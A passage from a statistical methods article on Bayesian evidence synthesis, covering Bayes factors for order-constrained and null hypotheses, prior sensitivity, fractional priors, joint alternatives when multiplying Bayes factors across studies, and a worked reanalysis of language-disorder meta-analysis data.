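The Bayes factor favors the ordering by 3 / 1.8, or 1.67, although the ordering's probability after the data is only 0.5. That probability started lower than the other hypothesis's and rose by a larger factor. Among the orders in which the young score higher than the old, the middle group lies between them in one out of three. After the data, that share is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, which is 1.67 times as high. Van Wonderen and colleagues state the general rule that a hypothesis with a lower fit is favored whenever its advantage in complexity outweighs its disadvantage in fit.

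Many statisticians regard this as a virtue, a form of Occam's razor that rewards risky predictions. But it leads to an odd result when analysts convert Bayes factors into posterior model probabilities. By default they give every hypothesis the same prior probability, which in the example gives the ordering a posterior model probability of 0.63 and "young above old" 0.37. The ordering cannot be the more probable claim, because whenever it is true, the young must score above the old.

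Mulder found the same contradiction in the discrimination data. When he gave equal prior probabilities to a null hypothesis, the ordering and the complement, the ordering's posterior probability was 0.12. When he compared the same null hypothesis only with the broader claim that the two effects are not both zero, that claim's posterior probability was 0.03. He proposes making prior probabilities proportional to complexity. In the age example, the ordering would start with a third of the probability of "young above old", because 1/6 is a third of 1/2. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 1.67 gives posterior odds of 0.56, which is the ratio of the two fits, and the contradiction disappears. However, a specific prediction then no longer gains posterior probability over the null hypothesis by being specific. Mulder recommends this prior for analysts who want to stay neutral about the constraints,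 and the Bayes factor still shows the reward for precision.

### The ceiling in each study

Fit is a proportion, so it cannot exceed 1. However large the study or the effect, the Bayes factor of a hypothesis against the unconstrained hypothesis therefore cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the hypothesis's complexity.

| Hypothesis | Complexity | Largest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient is positive | 1/2 | 2 |
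| One particular mean of three is the highest | 1/3 | 3 |
| Three means are in a fixed order | 1/6 | 6 |
| Three coefficients are positive, estimates uncorrelated | 1/8 | 8 |
| Three coefficients are positive, estimates correlating at −0.14 | 0.09 | 11 |
| Four means are in a fixed order | 1/24 | 24 |

Because its Bayes factor cannot exceed 2, a single study of a single direction can never score above the lowest category on Kass and Raftery's verbal scale, even with a million participants. But a perfect result for four ordered means counts as strong evidence.

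The Bayes factor quickly approaches its ceiling of 2. An estimate two standard errors above zero has a fit of 0.977 and a Bayes factor of 1.95. An estimate four standard errors above zero, which most researchers would consider overwhelming, raises the Bayes factor only to 2.00. An estimate two standard errors below zero has a fit of 0.023 and a Bayes factor of 0.046, or about 22 to 1 against the prediction, and stronger contrary results can push the Bayes factor arbitrarily close to zero.

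The ceiling exists because the unconstrained hypothesis contains the parameter values that the theory predicts, so it can never be far wrong when the theory is right. Testing against the complement removes the ceiling, and the next section examines the consequences. When studies are combined, their ceilings multiply, so studies with unequal complexities can contribute very different amounts to the total.

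### Hypotheses that fix an exact value

The null hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero does not fit this scheme directly. A continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero, so both fit and complexity would be zero and their ratio meaningless. The solution is to begin with a narrow interval around zero and shrink it. The share of a distribution inside a very narrow interval is roughly the interval's width times the height of the curve, or density, at zero. The width is the same for the prior and the posterior and cancels. What remains is the Savage–Dickey density ratio:

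BF for the null = posterior density at zero / prior density at zero

For the coin, the hypothesis fixes θ at 0.5. The uniform prior has a density of 1 there, and the posterior after eight heads in ten has a density of 0.48. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.48 for a fair coin, or 2.07 for bias, as before. Mulder and van Aert recommend this version because it is intuitive. The data support the null hypothesis if they raise the curve at zero and count against it if they lower it.

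Fit and complexity here are densities rather than shares. A density can be greater than 1, and its value depends on the units of measurement, but the ratio of fit to complexity does not.

Some theories combine equality and order constraints. Gu and colleagues analysed the 50 US states' average scores on the SAT, a university admissions test. The theory predicted that scores would rise with school spending, fall with the percentage of students taking the test, and not depend on the pupil-teacher ratio once the analysis accounted for spending. The theory's Bayes factor is the density ratio for the zero coefficient multiplied by the fit-to-complexity ratio for the two directions, given that the third coefficient is zero. If the density ratio were 3 and the two directions had a fit of 0.9 and a complexity of 0.25, the Bayes factor would be 3 × 3.6, or 10.8. *Bayes factor testing of equality and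 order constraints on measures of association* (2018) proves the formula for any set of linear constraints, provided the analyst obtains the constrained prior by truncating the unconstrained one.

### How the width of the prior changes the answer

The prior density at zero depends heavily on the prior's width, because spreading a distribution over more values lowers its density. Suppose an estimate lies two standard errors from zero, which just reaches conventional significance. One analyst uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of five standard errors, and another uses one ten times as wide.

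| | Prior 5 standard errors wide | Prior 50 standard errors wide |
|---|---|---|
| Prior density at zero | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Posterior density at zero | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| Bayes factor for the null hypothesis | 0.75 | 6.8 |
| Product over five such studies | 0.23 | 14,000 |
| Bayes factor for a positive effect | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Product over five such studies | 28 | 29 |

The posterior hardly changes, because the data dominate it. But the prior density falls tenfold, so the Bayes factor shifts from 1.3 to 1 against the null hypothesis to 6.8 to 1 in favor of it. Statisticians call this Bartlett's or Lindley's paradox. As the prior widens without limit, the support that any fixed estimate gives the null hypothesis also grows without limit.

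Multiplying the Bayes factors repeats the effect of the prior in every study. Over five such studies, the narrower prior gives about 4 to 1 against the null hypothesis and the wider prior about 14,000 to 1 for it, so the results differ by a factor of 62,000. If all five studies measured one common effect, pooling them would apply the prior only once. The evidence against the null would then be about 1,800 to 1 with the narrower prior and 200 to 1 with the wider one, so both priors would lead to the same conclusion.

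The wide prior in this example is unreasonable for most research topics. If the standard error is 0.1 standard deviations, a prior 50 standard errors wide implies an even chance that the true effect is larger than 3.4 standard deviations, which almost never happens in psychology. Mulder and van Aert warn against such priors because they give weight to implausibly large effects, which biases the result towards the null.

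But reasonable priors can also lead to opposite conclusions. Two widely used software packages for Bayesian meta-analysis set the default prior standard deviation for a standardised mean difference at 1, which is ten standard errors in this example. With that prior, the Bayes factor is 1.4 to 1 for the null hypothesis in each study and about 5 to 1 for it across the five studies. With a prior half as wide, the combined Bayes factor is 4 to 1 against the null.

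O'Hagan (1995), in *Fractional Bayes Factors for Model Comparison*, showed that as a sample grows, parameter estimates become less sensitive to the prior, but comparisons of hypotheses become more sensitive to it. A larger sample concentrates the likelihood on a narrow range of values. The marginal likelihood then depends on the height of the prior in that range, which even modest changes to the prior can alter considerably.

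### Why directions and orderings escape

A directional hypothesis avoids the problem because its complexity is the share of the prior on the predicted side of zero, which stays at 1/2 when a prior symmetric around zero is widened. The fit barely changes either, so in the table the Bayes factor for a positive effect is 1.95 under both priors.

Sales of breakfast cereal in 19 shops, each stocking one of four package designs, showed the same stability for orderings. Three theories ranked the designs differently. Klugkist and colleagues tried four priors on mean sales, with variances from 11.8 to 1,000 and centres from 0 to 100, and the posterior probability of the best theory stayed between 0.972 and 0.982. Because each theory fixed a complete order of the four means, its complexity was 1/24 under all four priors.

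The Bayes factor for a hypothesis that confines a parameter to a range still depends on the prior variance. Gu and colleagues considered an estimate of 0.2 with a variance of 0.02, and compared three hypotheses under a wide prior (variance 0.4) and a narrower one (variance 0.1). For an effect of exactly zero, the Bayes factor was 1.64 with the wide prior and 0.82 with the narrower one. For an effect between −0.5 and 0.5, it was 1.72 and 1.11. For an effect above zero, it was about 1.84 under both. A range around zero approximates "no effect", and a wider prior puts less probability inside that range, so the hypothesis counts as a more specific prediction and its Bayes factor rises.

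### Fractional priors

Researchers who test a null hypothesis therefore need a principled way to choose the prior's width. A prior that is flat over every possible value does not avoid this choice, because the area under it is infinite and its height is therefore an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels in estimation but not in a Bayes factor that compares an unknown effect with an effect of exactly zero, so the analyst could obtain any answer by changing it.

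One solution is to use part of the data to build the prior. The analyst updates the flat prior with a small training sample to make it proper, then tests the hypotheses on the remaining observations. The result depends on which observations are in the training sample, and a single outlier there can distort it. O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids having to choose a training sample by raising the likelihood of the whole data set to a small power b, which has roughly the same effect as training on a fraction b of the data.

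If the posterior is approximately normal, the fractional prior is too, with a standard deviation 1/√b times as large. The smallest fraction Gu and colleagues recommend is the number of independent constraints plus one, divided by the sample size n. With one constraint, b is 2/n, so the prior's standard deviation is 5 standard errors in a study with 50 participants and 50 standard errors in a study with 5,000. An estimate two standard errors from zero is a tiny effect in the larger study, so strong support for the null hypothesis makes more sense there.

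The choice of b remains partly a matter of judgement. O'Hagan proposed the smallest usable fraction when an analyst is confident of the model, 1/√n when robustness is a serious concern, and (log n)/n as a compromise. For a normal mean with known variance and an estimate z standard errors from zero, his Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is

BF = exp(−(1 − b) z² / 2) / √b

With 100 observations and z = 2, the smallest fraction, 0.01, gives a Bayes factor of 1.4 to 1 for the null hypothesis. The compromise gives 1.4 to 1 against it, and 1/√n gives 1.9 to 1 against. O'Hagan expected that the Bayes factor would almost always stay on one side of 1 as b varied. Borderline results like this one are exceptions, and a synthesis of small studies may contain many of them.

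For directions and orderings, the fraction does not matter, but the centre of the prior does. The original fractional prior is centred on the study's own estimate, because the fraction of the likelihood peaks there. Suppose b is 0.04 and the estimate is two standard errors above zero. The prior then has 65.5% of its weight above zero and the posterior has 97.7%, so the Bayes factor for a positive effect is 0.977 / 0.655, or 1.5. If the estimate were ten standard errors above zero, the prior would have 98% of its weight there and the Bayes factor would be 1.02, so a larger effect in the predicted direction would produce less evidence for the prediction.

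Gu and colleagues therefore follow earlier work by Mulder and centre the prior on the boundary of the hypothesis, which is zero for a direction and equal means for an ordering. Each direction then starts with a probability of 1/2, and small effects start out more plausible than large ones. For a range, they centre the prior on the middle of the range. The method can compare several hypotheses only if their boundaries share at least one point. It cannot compare "the two means are equal" with "the first mean exceeds the second by more than 1", because their boundaries share no point.

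When groups differ in size, using a single fraction for all the data gives larger groups narrower priors, so the six orders of three means are no longer equally probable. If the middle age group were twice the size of the other two, the complexity of the predicted order would rise from 0.167 to 0.196. Gu and colleagues restrict their method to data from one population or from groups of equal size. *Bayesian Evaluation of Informative Hypotheses for Multiple Populations* (2019) extends it to other designs, because a Bayes factor with a single fraction can be inconsistent there, meaning it may fail to settle on the true hypothesis as the data grow.

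### The objection from sequential coherence

Under the chain rule, analysing data in batches gives the same Bayes factor as analysing them all at once, provided the analyst fixes the prior before seeing any data. A fractional prior takes its width from the data, and O'Hagan acknowledged that fractional Bayes factors lack this property. When new data arrive, the analyst therefore has to recalculate the fractional Bayes factor from all the data, rather than multiply the old one by the evidence in the new data. The discrepancy can be modest. Suppose the 100 observations above came in two batches of 50 with identical means, and the fraction is 1/√n. The first batch gives 1.13 to 1 for the null hypothesis. Updating on the second batch with an ordinary Bayes factor gives a total of 1.7 to 1 against it, while recalculating on all 100 observations gives 1.9 to 1 against it.

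Defenders of evidence synthesis reply that the method does not require the prior in one study to match the posterior from another, because each study has its own parameters. Van Wonderen and colleagues therefore ask only that each study's prior suit that study. The total also does not depend on the order of the studies, because each fractional prior uses only its own study's data.

The reply succeeds for directions and orderings, since the fraction has no influence on their Bayes factors, but it is less reassuring for null hypotheses. Under the reply, each study can use any appropriate prior, but several widths can be appropriate for the same study. Five studies, each with an estimate two standard errors from zero, can yield 4 to 1 against the null or 5 to 1 for it, depending on the width chosen. Mulder and van Aert add that choosing priors is harder when studies measure effects on fundamentally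 different scales, which is the situation evidence synthesis is meant for. They describe one general option, a unit-information prior, which contains as much information as a single observation. It can apply one rule to every study, whatever the scale, although its width in standard errors still grows with the square root of the sample size.

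## What the product supports, and against which alternative

The product of several Bayes factors compares two claims about every study at once. Suppose T independent studies each test a hypothesis Hₜ against an alternative Aₜ, and each study has its own parameters. If every study's hypothesis holds, the probability of all the data is the product of the studies' marginal likelihoods, and the same is true of the alternatives. Therefore

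BF₁ × … × BF_T = P(all data | H₁ and … and H_T) / P(all data | A₁ and … and A_T)

The product measures support for the joint hypothesis that each study's own hypothesis holds, against the joint alternative that each study's own alternative holds. If the alternative is the null or the complement, neither joint hypothesis covers cases where the theory's prediction holds in some studies and fails in others.

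### Every study, or the average of the studies

A meta-analysis usually tests whether the average effect differs from zero, which is a different question from whether the hypothesis holds in every study. An average can be positive while some effects are negative. In *All for one or some for all?*, Klaassen, Zedelius and colleagues (2017) treat each participant in an experiment as a separate study and multiply the participants' Bayes factors. They explain why with an example from Hamaker. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, but each person makes more mistakes when they type faster. A relationship found across a group can therefore be reversed within each member.

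There is also a positive case for asking about every study. *Beyond Overall Effects* (Rouder, Haaf and colleagues, 2019) argues that the average is often hard to defend because it partly reflects how researchers chose to design their studies. If most laboratories measured risk-taking with a card game, the average would lean towards the results from that game. The paper suggests looking instead for relations that are stable across all the studies.

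Suppose three studies each estimate an effect with a standard error of 0.1, and their estimates are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. A random-effects meta-analysis puts the average effect at 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, which leaves its sign uncertain. The claim that the effect is positive in every study, however, looks wrong, because the third estimate is two standard errors below zero. Whether the product of Bayes factors reflects this depends on the alternative hypothesis.

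### Null, complement and unconstrained

The earlier sections gave the Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis, fit divided by complexity. The Bayes factor against the complement follows from it, because the complement's fit is 1 − f and its complexity is 1 − c. Volker and Klugkist divide one ratio by the other:

BF against the complement = (f / c) / ((1 − f) / (1 − c))

For a directional hypothesis, which has a complexity of 1/2, this reduces to f / (1 − f). Eight heads in ten tosses give the hypothesis of a bias towards heads a fit of 0.967, so its Bayes factor over its complement is 0.967 / 0.033, or 29.6. The same tosses give it a Bayes factor of 4.0 over a fair coin and 1.93 over the unconstrained hypothesis.

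The Bayes factor has a ceiling, 1/c, only against the unconstrained hypothesis, as the previous section explained. It grows without limit against the complement as the fit f approaches 1, because 1 − f approaches zero. It also has no limit against the null hypothesis, because a large enough estimate can make a zero effect arbitrarily improbable. Van Wonderen and colleagues call the complement the most powerful alternative for testing a single informative hypothesis, because the two do not overlap.

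The three-study example shows how multiplying the Bayes factors affects these differences. In the table, each study's effect has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the hypothesis in each study is that the effect is positive.

| Joint alternative | Estimate 0.4 | Estimate 0.4 | Estimate −0.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null: the effect is zero in every study | 860 | 860 | 0.067 | 49,000 |
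| Complement: the effect is negative in every study | 22,800 | 22,800 | 0.0256 | 13 million |
| Unconstrained: the effect has any value in every study | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.050 | 0.20 |

When each study tests a positive effect against its complement, the data favour "positive in every study" over "negative in every study" by 13 million to 1, although the third effect is probably negative. The ratio is this large because the first two estimates make "negative in every study" almost impossible, so "positive in every study" fits less badly. The data favour the unconstrained hypothesis, which allows two positive effects and one negative one, over "positive in every study" by 5 to 1.

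When the alternative is the null hypothesis, exactly opposite results can still favour a positive effect in both studies. An estimate four standard errors above zero favours a positive effect over the null by 860 to 1. An estimate four standard errors below zero favours the null by only about 27 to 1, because such an estimate is unlikely under either hypothesis. Together, the two results favour "positive in both" over "zero in both" by 32 to 1. If each study instead compares a positive effect with its complement, the results cancel out. If each compares it with the unconstrained hypothesis, the product is 5,700 to 1 against "positive in both".

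In a single study, the Bayes factors against the unconstrained hypothesis and against the complement always fall on the same side of 1. Klaassen and colleagues noticed that the combined Bayes factors can fall on opposite sides. They take the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, and expect that when the two means fall on opposite sides of 1, both will generally be close to 1. The example above is an exception, with geometric means of 237 against the complement and 0.58 against the unconstrained hypothesis.

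### Joint alternatives that nobody chose

Analysts choose an alternative for each study separately, and multiplying the Bayes factors then determines the joint alternative. At a conference in July 2026, Heck and Groot warned in *Specifying meaningful joint hypotheses across studies* that an alternative that arises "automatically" in this way may have no clear theoretical meaning, which makes it unclear what the product supports.

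Some joint alternatives make sense. "No effect in any study" is what a thorough sceptic believes. "A negative effect in every study" fits a rival theory that predicts the opposite, and van Wonderen and colleagues recommend the complement for that situation, provided that a null effect is very unlikely. The complement of an ordering is harder to interpret. In the studies of age and risk-taking, the joint complement is that risk-taking does not fall with age in the slope study and that the three age groups follow any order but the predicted one in the other study, a combination no theory predicts. Mixed alternatives are even stranger. A reviewer who multiplies one published Bayes factor against a null hypothesis by another against a complement is testing the theory against the hypothesis that the first study has no effect and the second has some order other than the predicted one.

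Most people who doubt a general theory suspect that its prediction fails somewhere, not that it fails everywhere. The prediction either holds or fails in each of T studies, so there are 2ᵀ possible patterns. One is the joint hypothesis that it holds in every study, and the other 2ᵀ − 1 together make up the alternative that it fails in at least one.

Let Bₜ be study t's Bayes factor for its hypothesis against its complement. Each failure in a pattern multiplies the probability of the data, relative to the joint hypothesis, by 1/Bₜ. Summing over all the patterns gives (1 + 1/B₁) × … × (1 + 1/B_T), and subtracting 1 removes the joint hypothesis itself. If the remaining patterns are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the data under the alternative is the sum divided by 2ᵀ − 1. The Bayes factor for the joint hypothesis is therefore

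BF = (2ᵀ − 1) / [(1 + 1/B₁) × … × (1 + 1/B_T) − 1]

Suppose three studies each favour their hypothesis over its complement by 9 to 1.

| Pattern | Number of patterns | Relative probability of the data under each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in one study | 3 | 1/9 | 0.333 |
| Fails in two studies | 3 | 1/81 | 0.037 |
| Fails in all three | 1 | 1/729 | 0.001 |

The total is 0.372, which averages 0.053 over the seven patterns, so the Bayes factor is 1 / 0.053, or about 18.8. Multiplying the studies' Bayes factors gives 729 because it uses only the last row, which is the least plausible of the three given the data.

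A second calculation gives the same number. Someone who starts by giving each study's hypothesis an independent even chance ends with a probability of 0.9 for each, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for all three together. The odds on the joint hypothesis rise from 1:7 to about 2.7:1, a factor of 18.8. Someone who believes that the prediction must hold in all three studies or in none should use 729 instead.

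Groot's posted correction to the talk supports this derivation on the main point. The talk added up the parts of the alternative, and the correction calls for a uniformly weighted sum, which introduces the factor 2ᵀ − 1. Groot writes that the Bayes factor must be "divided" by this number. That is right for the summed alternative, or for a Bayes factor with the alternative in the numerator, but a Bayes factor with the joint hypothesis in the numerator must be multiplied by it. In the example, the plain sum gives 1 / 0.372, or 2.7, and multiplying by seven gives 18.8. Dividing by seven would give 0.38, which is evidence against a hypothesis that all three studies support.

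Equal weights are a choice, and they match the studies' own priors when every hypothesis has a complexity of 1/2. An ordering of three means has a complexity of 1/6, so under the unconstrained prior the prediction is much more likely to fail in all three studies than in just one. If three orderings each have a Bayes factor of 9 against their complement, the joint Bayes factor is 78 with those prior weights and 18.8 with equal weights. Both are far below the product, 729.

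Klaassen and colleagues test a hypothesis against the unconstrained hypothesis and get a product of 64. They describe this as showing that the tested hypothesis is 64 times more likely to hold for everyone than not to hold for everyone. But the unconstrained hypothesis includes the case where the tested hypothesis holds for everyone. In one of their illustrations, the 64 comes from two people with Bayes factors of 9.00 and 7.11. If the tested hypothesis were a complete ordering of four conditions, its fit would be 0.375 for one person and 0.296 for the other. The probability that both follow the order would then be only 0.11, up from 1 in 576 before the data. The Bayes factor against "not both" would be 72, close to 64, but their description makes a large increase in a small probability sound like near-certainty.

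### Ten results on language disorder

The choice of alternative can matter a lot even when every study points the same way. For example, a 2017 meta-analysis by Lammertink and colleagues examined statistical learning in people with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language. Statistical learning here means picking up regularities in speech, such as which sounds tend to follow one another. The meta-analysis covered ten effect sizes from eight studies, with no participants in common. People without the disorder did better by 0.54 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71).

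Van Wonderen and colleagues reanalysed the ten effect sizes with Bayesian evidence synthesis. The hypothesis in each study was that people without the disorder score higher. The table gives the hypothesis's posterior model probability against each alternative in turn, starting from even odds. Results 5 to 7 come from three conditions of one study.

| Result | Against the null | Against the complement | Against the unconstrained hypothesis |
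|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.94 | above 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.67 |

All three combined probabilities exceed 0.99, so van Wonderen and colleagues report overwhelming evidence for the hypothesis whichever alternative is used. But the underlying Bayes factors differ greatly. With even prior odds, a probability p corresponds to a Bayes factor of p / (1 − p), so readers can calculate the products from the table.

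The product is roughly 11,000 against the null. Results 3, 5, 6 and 9 favour the null by a combined 64 to 1 or so, and the other six favour an effect by a combined 730,000 to 1 or so. The product is roughly 400 against the unconstrained hypothesis. Each result can contribute at most a factor of 2, so no probability in the last column exceeds 0.67, and ten perfect results would give 1,024. The product is more than 100 trillion against the complement, because the table gives almost no support to the claim that people with the disorder do better in all ten.

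In the reanalysis, Van Wonderen and colleagues also tested the positive, null and unconstrained hypotheses together, and obtained combined probabilities of 0.995, less than 0.001 and 0.005. These imply a Bayes factor of about 200 for the positive hypothesis over the unconstrained one, half the figure rebuilt from the table. The two figures should match, because adding a third hypothesis should not change the ratio between the other two, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. Either figure is very strong evidence for the positive hypothesis over the unconstrained one.

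The formula for "at least one failure" adds two comparisons that the reanalysis did not make.

| Alternative to "positive in all ten" | Bayes factor for "positive in all ten" |
|---|---|
| Negative in all ten | more than 100 trillion |
| Zero in all ten | about 11,000 |
| Negative in at least one, positive in the rest | about 700 |
| Any value in each of the ten | about 400 |
| Zero in at least one, positive in the rest | about 2 |

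The last row is surprising because the ten results are overwhelming evidence that the difference exists in at least one study, but almost no evidence that it exists in every study. The data are about 64 times more likely if the difference is positive in six results and absent in results 3, 5, 6 and 9 than if it is positive in all ten, although an analyst can only pick out that pattern after seeing the data.

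This does not mean that the difference was absent in four samples. Each study had only a 36% to 79% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and weak positive estimates from small studies tend to favour the null. Lammertink and colleagues estimated the variation in true effects at zero, so a single effect of about half a standard deviation explains all ten results more simply. Evidence synthesis cannot use that explanation because it estimates each study's effect separately. If the priors are independent and symmetric around zero, it therefore gives a probability of only about 0.40 that all ten effects are positive, even though the meta-analysis leaves little doubt that their average is positive.

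Van Wonderen and colleagues also tested a narrower hypothesis, that the difference lies between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, against its complement. The combined probability again exceeded 0.99, which they take as compelling evidence of a medium-sized deficit. The joint complement here is that the difference lies outside that range in all ten results, whether too small, too large or reversed. Rejecting this does not show that the difference lies inside the range in all ten. In result 5, for example, a fit of 0.70 corresponds to an estimate only about half a standard error above zero.

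A combined probability also does not show how much the studies agree. Van Wonderen and colleagues point out that a combined probability of 0.50 can arise when every study is inconclusive, or when half the studies support one hypothesis at 0.90 and the other half support its rival just as strongly. They therefore advise reporting the individual results next to the combined one.

### The same data under five models

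Mulder and van Aert analysed the same ten effect sizes under the common-effect, random-effects and fixed-effects models and two hybrid models. The fixed-effects model is the one that multiplies the separate Bayes factors. One hybrid averages the common-effect and random-effects models, weighted by their probabilities. The other allows the variation between studies to be smaller than chance alone would produce. Mulder and van Aert tested the hypothesis that an effect exists in either direction against the alternative that the effect is exactly zero.

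The evidence for an effect was very strong under all five models. The Bayes factor exceeded 1,000 under the common-effect and model-averaging approaches and 100 under the other two models of an average effect. Under the random-effects model, the probability that the average effect is zero was 0.007. This agreement is unsurprising, since the hybrid models gave no strong evidence that the true effects vary, with probabilities of 0.570 and 0.355 for such variation.

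The evidence accumulated differently, however. Mulder and van Aert added the results in order of publication, and under the fixed-effects model the evidence for an effect fell at studies 6 to 8 because each favoured the null. Five of the ten results date from 2014 and are fifth to ninth in that order. Three of those five favour the null in van Wonderen and colleagues' table, so they are probably studies 6 to 8. Together they divide the running product by about 18, based on that table's figures. Mulder and van Aert take the drop as a sign of how sensitive the product is to single studies.

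In the language data the choice of question made little difference, because the effects hardly varied. They did vary in Mulder and van Aert's simulation, described earlier, and there the product rejected a null hypothesis that the other models mildly favoured. The ten simulated studies had standard errors between 0.2 and 0.8, and the disagreement was clear when the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.75. At that level, half of the true effects lie more than 0.5 from zero, so the hypothesis that every study has a zero effect is badly wrong even though the average effect is exactly zero.

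The four models of an average effect differed much less from one another. When effects varied widely across studies, the random-effects model and the two hybrids gave practically identical results. When effects barely varied, the random-effects model gave the weakest support for the null because it overestimated the uncertainty, and the hybrid that allows unusually small variation gave the strongest.

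## What happens to the product as studies accumulate

In the language-disorder data, the running product rose with some results and fell with others. Over ten studies, one or two unusual results can determine its final value. Over many similar studies, the chance variation averages out, and whether the product grows or shrinks depends on the expected log Bayes factor per study.

Taking logs turns the product into a sum. If each study has an expected log Bayes factor of m, the log of the product after T studies is about T × m, plus chance variation that grows only with the square root of T. The product therefore eventually passes any threshold if m is positive and approaches zero if m is negative. More studies of the same kind cannot change the sign of m, so they only make the verdict firmer, even if it is wrong.

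### The expected log Bayes factor for a direction

Suppose every study tests whether an effect is positive, against the unconstrained hypothesis. Let z be the study's estimate divided by its standard error. If the prior is much wider than the standard error, the posterior is close to a normal curve centred on the estimate, and the fit is Φ(z), the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The complexity is 1/2, so

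log BF = log 2 + log Φ(z)

Across repeated studies, z varies with a standard deviation of 1 around the noncentrality, which is the true effect divided by the standard error. The expected log Bayes factor is log 2 plus the mean of log Φ(z) over this distribution.

If the true effect is zero, Φ(z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its log averages −1. The Bayes factor is 2Φ(z), so its expected log is 0.69 − 1, or −0.31. The Bayes factor averages exactly 1, but whether the product tends to grow or shrink as studies accumulate depends on the average log. Half of these studies have Bayes factors between 1 and 2, and the other half have Bayes factors between 0 and 1. A single Bayes factor of 0.1 outweighs three of 2. After ten studies the log of the product averages −3.1, which corresponds to about 22 to 1 for the unconstrained hypothesis.

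The table repeats the calculation for other noncentralities. Power here is the chance that a two-sided significance test at the 5% level detects the effect.

| Noncentrality | Power | Expected log Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis | Expected log Bayes factor against the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.39 | 7% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 0.19 | 1.29 |
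| 1 | 17% | 0.33 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.60 | 4.1 |

Against the unconstrained hypothesis, the expected value is positive only when the noncentrality exceeds about 0.39. If the effect is positive but its noncentrality is below that threshold, the hypothesis that it is positive loses support, on average, with each added study. The threshold is low. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, a study reaches it with about 15 participants in total, but needs 788 for the conventional 80% power.

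### Why a true hypothesis can lose

The hypothesis "the effect is positive" can lose support even when it is true, because the Bayes factor tests it together with a prior on the size of the effect. That prior is the upper half of a wide curve, so most of its weight lies on effects several standard errors above zero. If the true effect is only 0.2 standard errors above zero, 42% of estimates come out negative, and the hypothesis gives such estimates a low probability. The unconstrained hypothesis puts half its weight on negative effects, so it predicts negative estimates better.

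If the true effects followed the prior, the expected log Bayes factor for the true hypothesis could never be negative. It can be negative only when the true effects are much smaller, relative to the standard error, than the prior implies.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) simulates 500 normal observations with a true mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and measures the evidence against a mean of zero by multiplying likelihood ratios, without using a prior. The evidence grows fastest when the analyst sets the alternative at exactly 0.3, and more slowly at 0.1. For an alternative mean of θ, the expected log likelihood ratio per observation is 0.3θ − θ²/2, which is 0.025 at θ = 0.1, 0.045 at 0.3, zero at 0.6 and −0.035 at 0.7. An analyst who predicts the right direction but more than twice the true size therefore accumulates evidence against an effect that exists.

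### One hundred and fifty small studies

Volker and Klugkist simulated this situation with the six correlated predictors described earlier. One predictor has no effect on the outcome, three have equal small effects, and two have effects two and three times as large. In simulations 9 to 11, the predictors together explain 9% of the variance in the outcome, and each study has either 25 or 200 participants. Volker and Klugkist multiplied the Bayes factors of 1 to 150 such studies and repeated this 1,000 times.

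Simulation 9 tests the hypothesis that one of the small coefficients is positive, which is true because the coefficient is 0.054. Its standard error is about 0.26 with 25 participants and 0.077 with 200. The noncentrality is therefore about 0.2 at the smaller sample size, which is below the threshold, and about 0.7 at the larger, which is above it. The normal approximation predicts the following log products.

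| | 25 participants per study | 200 participants per study |
|---|---|---|
| Against the unconstrained hypothesis, per study | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Against the unconstrained hypothesis, after 150 studies | −21 | 29 |
| Against the complement, per study | 0.36 | 1.29 |
| Against the complement, after 150 studies | 54 | 193 |

The simulation results match all four signs. With 25 participants per study, support for the true hypothesis over the unconstrained one kept falling, and after 150 studies the unconstrained hypothesis was clearly favored. With 200 participants per study, the true hypothesis was consistently favored. Support for the true hypothesis over its complement grew at both sample sizes, and faster with 200 participants.

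Volker and Klugkist describe the studies with a sample size of 200 as adequately powered, but a significance test would detect this coefficient only about 11% of the time. Multiplying the Bayes factors can give the right verdict even when each study would be considered hopelessly underpowered on its own, provided each is above the threshold.

Together, the small studies have 3,750 participants, and pooling them would place the estimate about three standard errors above zero, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for a positive effect over a negative one. But the product comparing a positive effect with the unconstrained hypothesis is about a billion to one against the positive effect. The product against the complement correctly favors a positive effect but is far too large, since its log of 54 corresponds to odds with 24 digits. As in the earlier three-study example, it is this large because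 the joint alternative, here "negative in all 150 studies", is very implausible.

### Why the complement rescues a single direction

The Bayes factor for a direction against its complement is Φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)). Changing the sign of z inverts this ratio, so an estimate one standard error below zero cancels an estimate one standard error above it. The expected log Bayes factor is therefore zero when the effect is zero and positive for any positive effect, however small. The Bayes factor against the unconstrained hypothesis lacks this symmetry because it cannot exceed 2. Volker and Klugkist give the example of a study with a fit of 0.1, which has a Bayes factor of 0.2. Two further studies that fit perfectly raise the product only to 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 0.8.

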